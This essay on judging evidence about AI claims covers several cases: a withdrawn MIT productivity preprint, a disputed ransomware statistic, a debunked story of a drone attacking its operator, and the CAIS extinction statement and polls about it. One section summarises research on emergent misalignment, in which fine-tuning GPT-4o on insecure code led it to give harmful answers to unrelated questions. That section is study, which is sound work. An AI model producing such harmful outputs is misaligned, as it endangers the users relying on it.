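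A working paper is usually a draft that no outside reviewer has approved. Many readers took MIT's name to mean that MIT stood behind the number, when it only showed where two of the authors worked. The name also made Safe Security's commercial interest easier to overlook. If the company had published the figure alone, readers would probably have discounted it as marketing.

### A preprint that floored an economist

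Claims about AI's benefits can fail in the same way. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, wrote a paper dated 26 November 2024 about an unnamed US company that gave its materials scientists an AI tool. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study* (2025), teams with the tool appeared to produce 44% more new materials, file 39% more patents and generate 17% more product innovations than teams without it.

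The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu, who had just won a Nobel Prize, and David Autor both praised the doctoral student's paper. Autor told the Wall Street Journal he was "floored", according to TechCrunch's *MIT disavows doctoral student paper on AI's productivity benefits*. Futurism reports that the Wall Street Journal, Nature and The Atlantic all covered the findings. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* notes that the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service also referred to them.

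Acemoglu and Autor are leading authorities on how technology affects work, so their praise was a reasonable signal, but it was weaker than it looked. Both taught in the author's department and were thanked in a footnote to the paper, so they were not independent judges. Autor's amazement was also a reason for caution, because people are amazed by results they thought unlikely. Whether a laboratory could suddenly discover 44% more materials is also partly a question for materials science. According to ITC.ua's *Not sure about the veracity*, the first doubts came from a scientist trained in that subject, who asked MIT professors how the tool worked.

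Acemoglu and Autor took their concerns to MIT, which began a confidential review in early February 2025. On 16 May, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It had also asked arXiv to mark the preprint as withdrawn, because the author had not done so when told to.

The Congressional Research Service's report is dated 27 March, about seven weeks after the review began. By then the economists who had praised the paper doubted it, but because the review was confidential, the public had seen only their praise.

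MIT has not explained what was wrong with the data, citing student privacy laws and its own policies. Readers therefore have to trust the correction, as they did the original finding. They have more reason to this time, because the announcement embarrassed both the university and the two economists.

### Why some corrections take months

| Claim | First published | Public correction | Days between |
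|---|---|---|---|
| Drone attacked its operator | 26 May 2023 | 2 June 2023 | 7 |
| AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks | 10 April 2025 | by 3 November 2025 | up to 207 |
| AI tool led to 44% more new materials | 26 November 2024 | 16 May 2025 | 171 |

Reporters quickly debunked the drone story by asking the organisation that had supposedly run the test. If every outlet had asked before publishing, most of the false headlines would never have appeared. The evidence against the ransomware figure was in the paper's tables for months, but MIT Sloan acted only after a well-known specialist complained. Outsiders could not check Toner-Rodgers's data because the company was anonymous, so they could only ask questions and wait for MIT.

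The publishers learned of all these errors from others. The Royal Aeronautical Society added its notice after hearing from Hamilton, and MIT Sloan acted after outside critics objected. arXiv was still hosting the Toner-Rodgers preprint when MIT asked for it to be withdrawn. Toner-Rodgers had submitted the paper to the Quarterly Journal of Economics, which never published it, so a reader who waited for the journal's decision would have avoided the mistake.

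### Waiting for Nature

Waiting in the same way would also have delayed a reader interested in emergent misalignment. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues posted their preprint about it on 24 February 2025. They had trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The trained model gave harmful answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code.

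The International Conference on Machine Learning accepted a version that spring. In June, researchers at OpenAI and a separate group led by Edward Turner and Anna Soligo reported the same kind of effect after training models on other harmful material, such as bad medical advice. Nature published its version on 14 January 2026, almost 11 months after the preprint.

A reader who waited for Nature got a fuller paper and the judgement of another set of reviewers. How much that helped depends on what else the reader knew by then. Suppose someone gave the finding a 50% chance of being sound in February 2025, and each successful reproduction was four times as likely if the finding was sound as if it was not. Two independent reproductions would have raised the reader's confidence to 94% by June. If Nature's acceptance has a likelihood ratio of two, like the imaginary venue used earlier, it would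 then have added only three percentage points. Someone who relied on Nature alone would have waited another seven months and reached only 67%.

These ratios are invented, and the later teams built on the original method, so their results were not fully independent. But readers probably learned more from the reproductions than from the journal, and learned it sooner. The later teams could reproduce the work because Betley's team had released its code and data. This difference from the Toner-Rodgers paper was visible from the start.

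Readers who waited for the journal lost time. A company that trained its own models had good reason to test for the problem in February 2025, because a test required few resources and would have done little harm if the finding had turned out to be wrong. A legislator drafting a law around a single experiment had more reason to wait, but it would have been better to wait for the reproductions in June than for the journal.

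### A sentence and its signatures

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single 22-word sentence calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority comparable to pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contains no argument, data or probability, and readers had no experiment to repeat. If it persuaded people, it did so through its list of signatories, which included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

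The list was good evidence that people at the top of the field took extinction seriously, which many readers had not known, but much weaker evidence of how likely extinction was. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can sign such a sentence as readily as someone who puts it at 50%, since a 1% chance of losing everyone is reason enough to make preventing it a priority. And because the sentence is a recommendation, later events are unlikely to correct it the way the Air Force corrected the drone story.

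Pollsters soon asked Americans whether they agreed with the statement. In one survey, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. An August 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, found that 70% of voters agreed. Kestin and Soares later reused the wording for their Harvard audience.

After the first of these polls, the same researchers asked a new sample to explain their answers. They sorted the comments of the 31% who disagreed by reason, and a comment could count towards more than one.

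| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

The most common objection was to ranking AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, so some of these people might still support action to reduce the risk. Many said climate change was more urgent. Respondents younger than the median age were more likely than older ones to say other problems mattered more (43% against 28%), but the researchers had not predicted this and wanted a larger study to confirm it.

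None of the recurring reasons respondents gave mentioned who had signed. The signatures may have made little difference to the people who disagreed, or respondents may have been reacting only to the sentence in front of them. The researchers also warn that people don't always know why they hold a view.

Campaigners can fairly cite these polls as evidence of public support for action. But if people agreed because famous scientists had signed, their agreement is not further evidence that AI could cause extinction.
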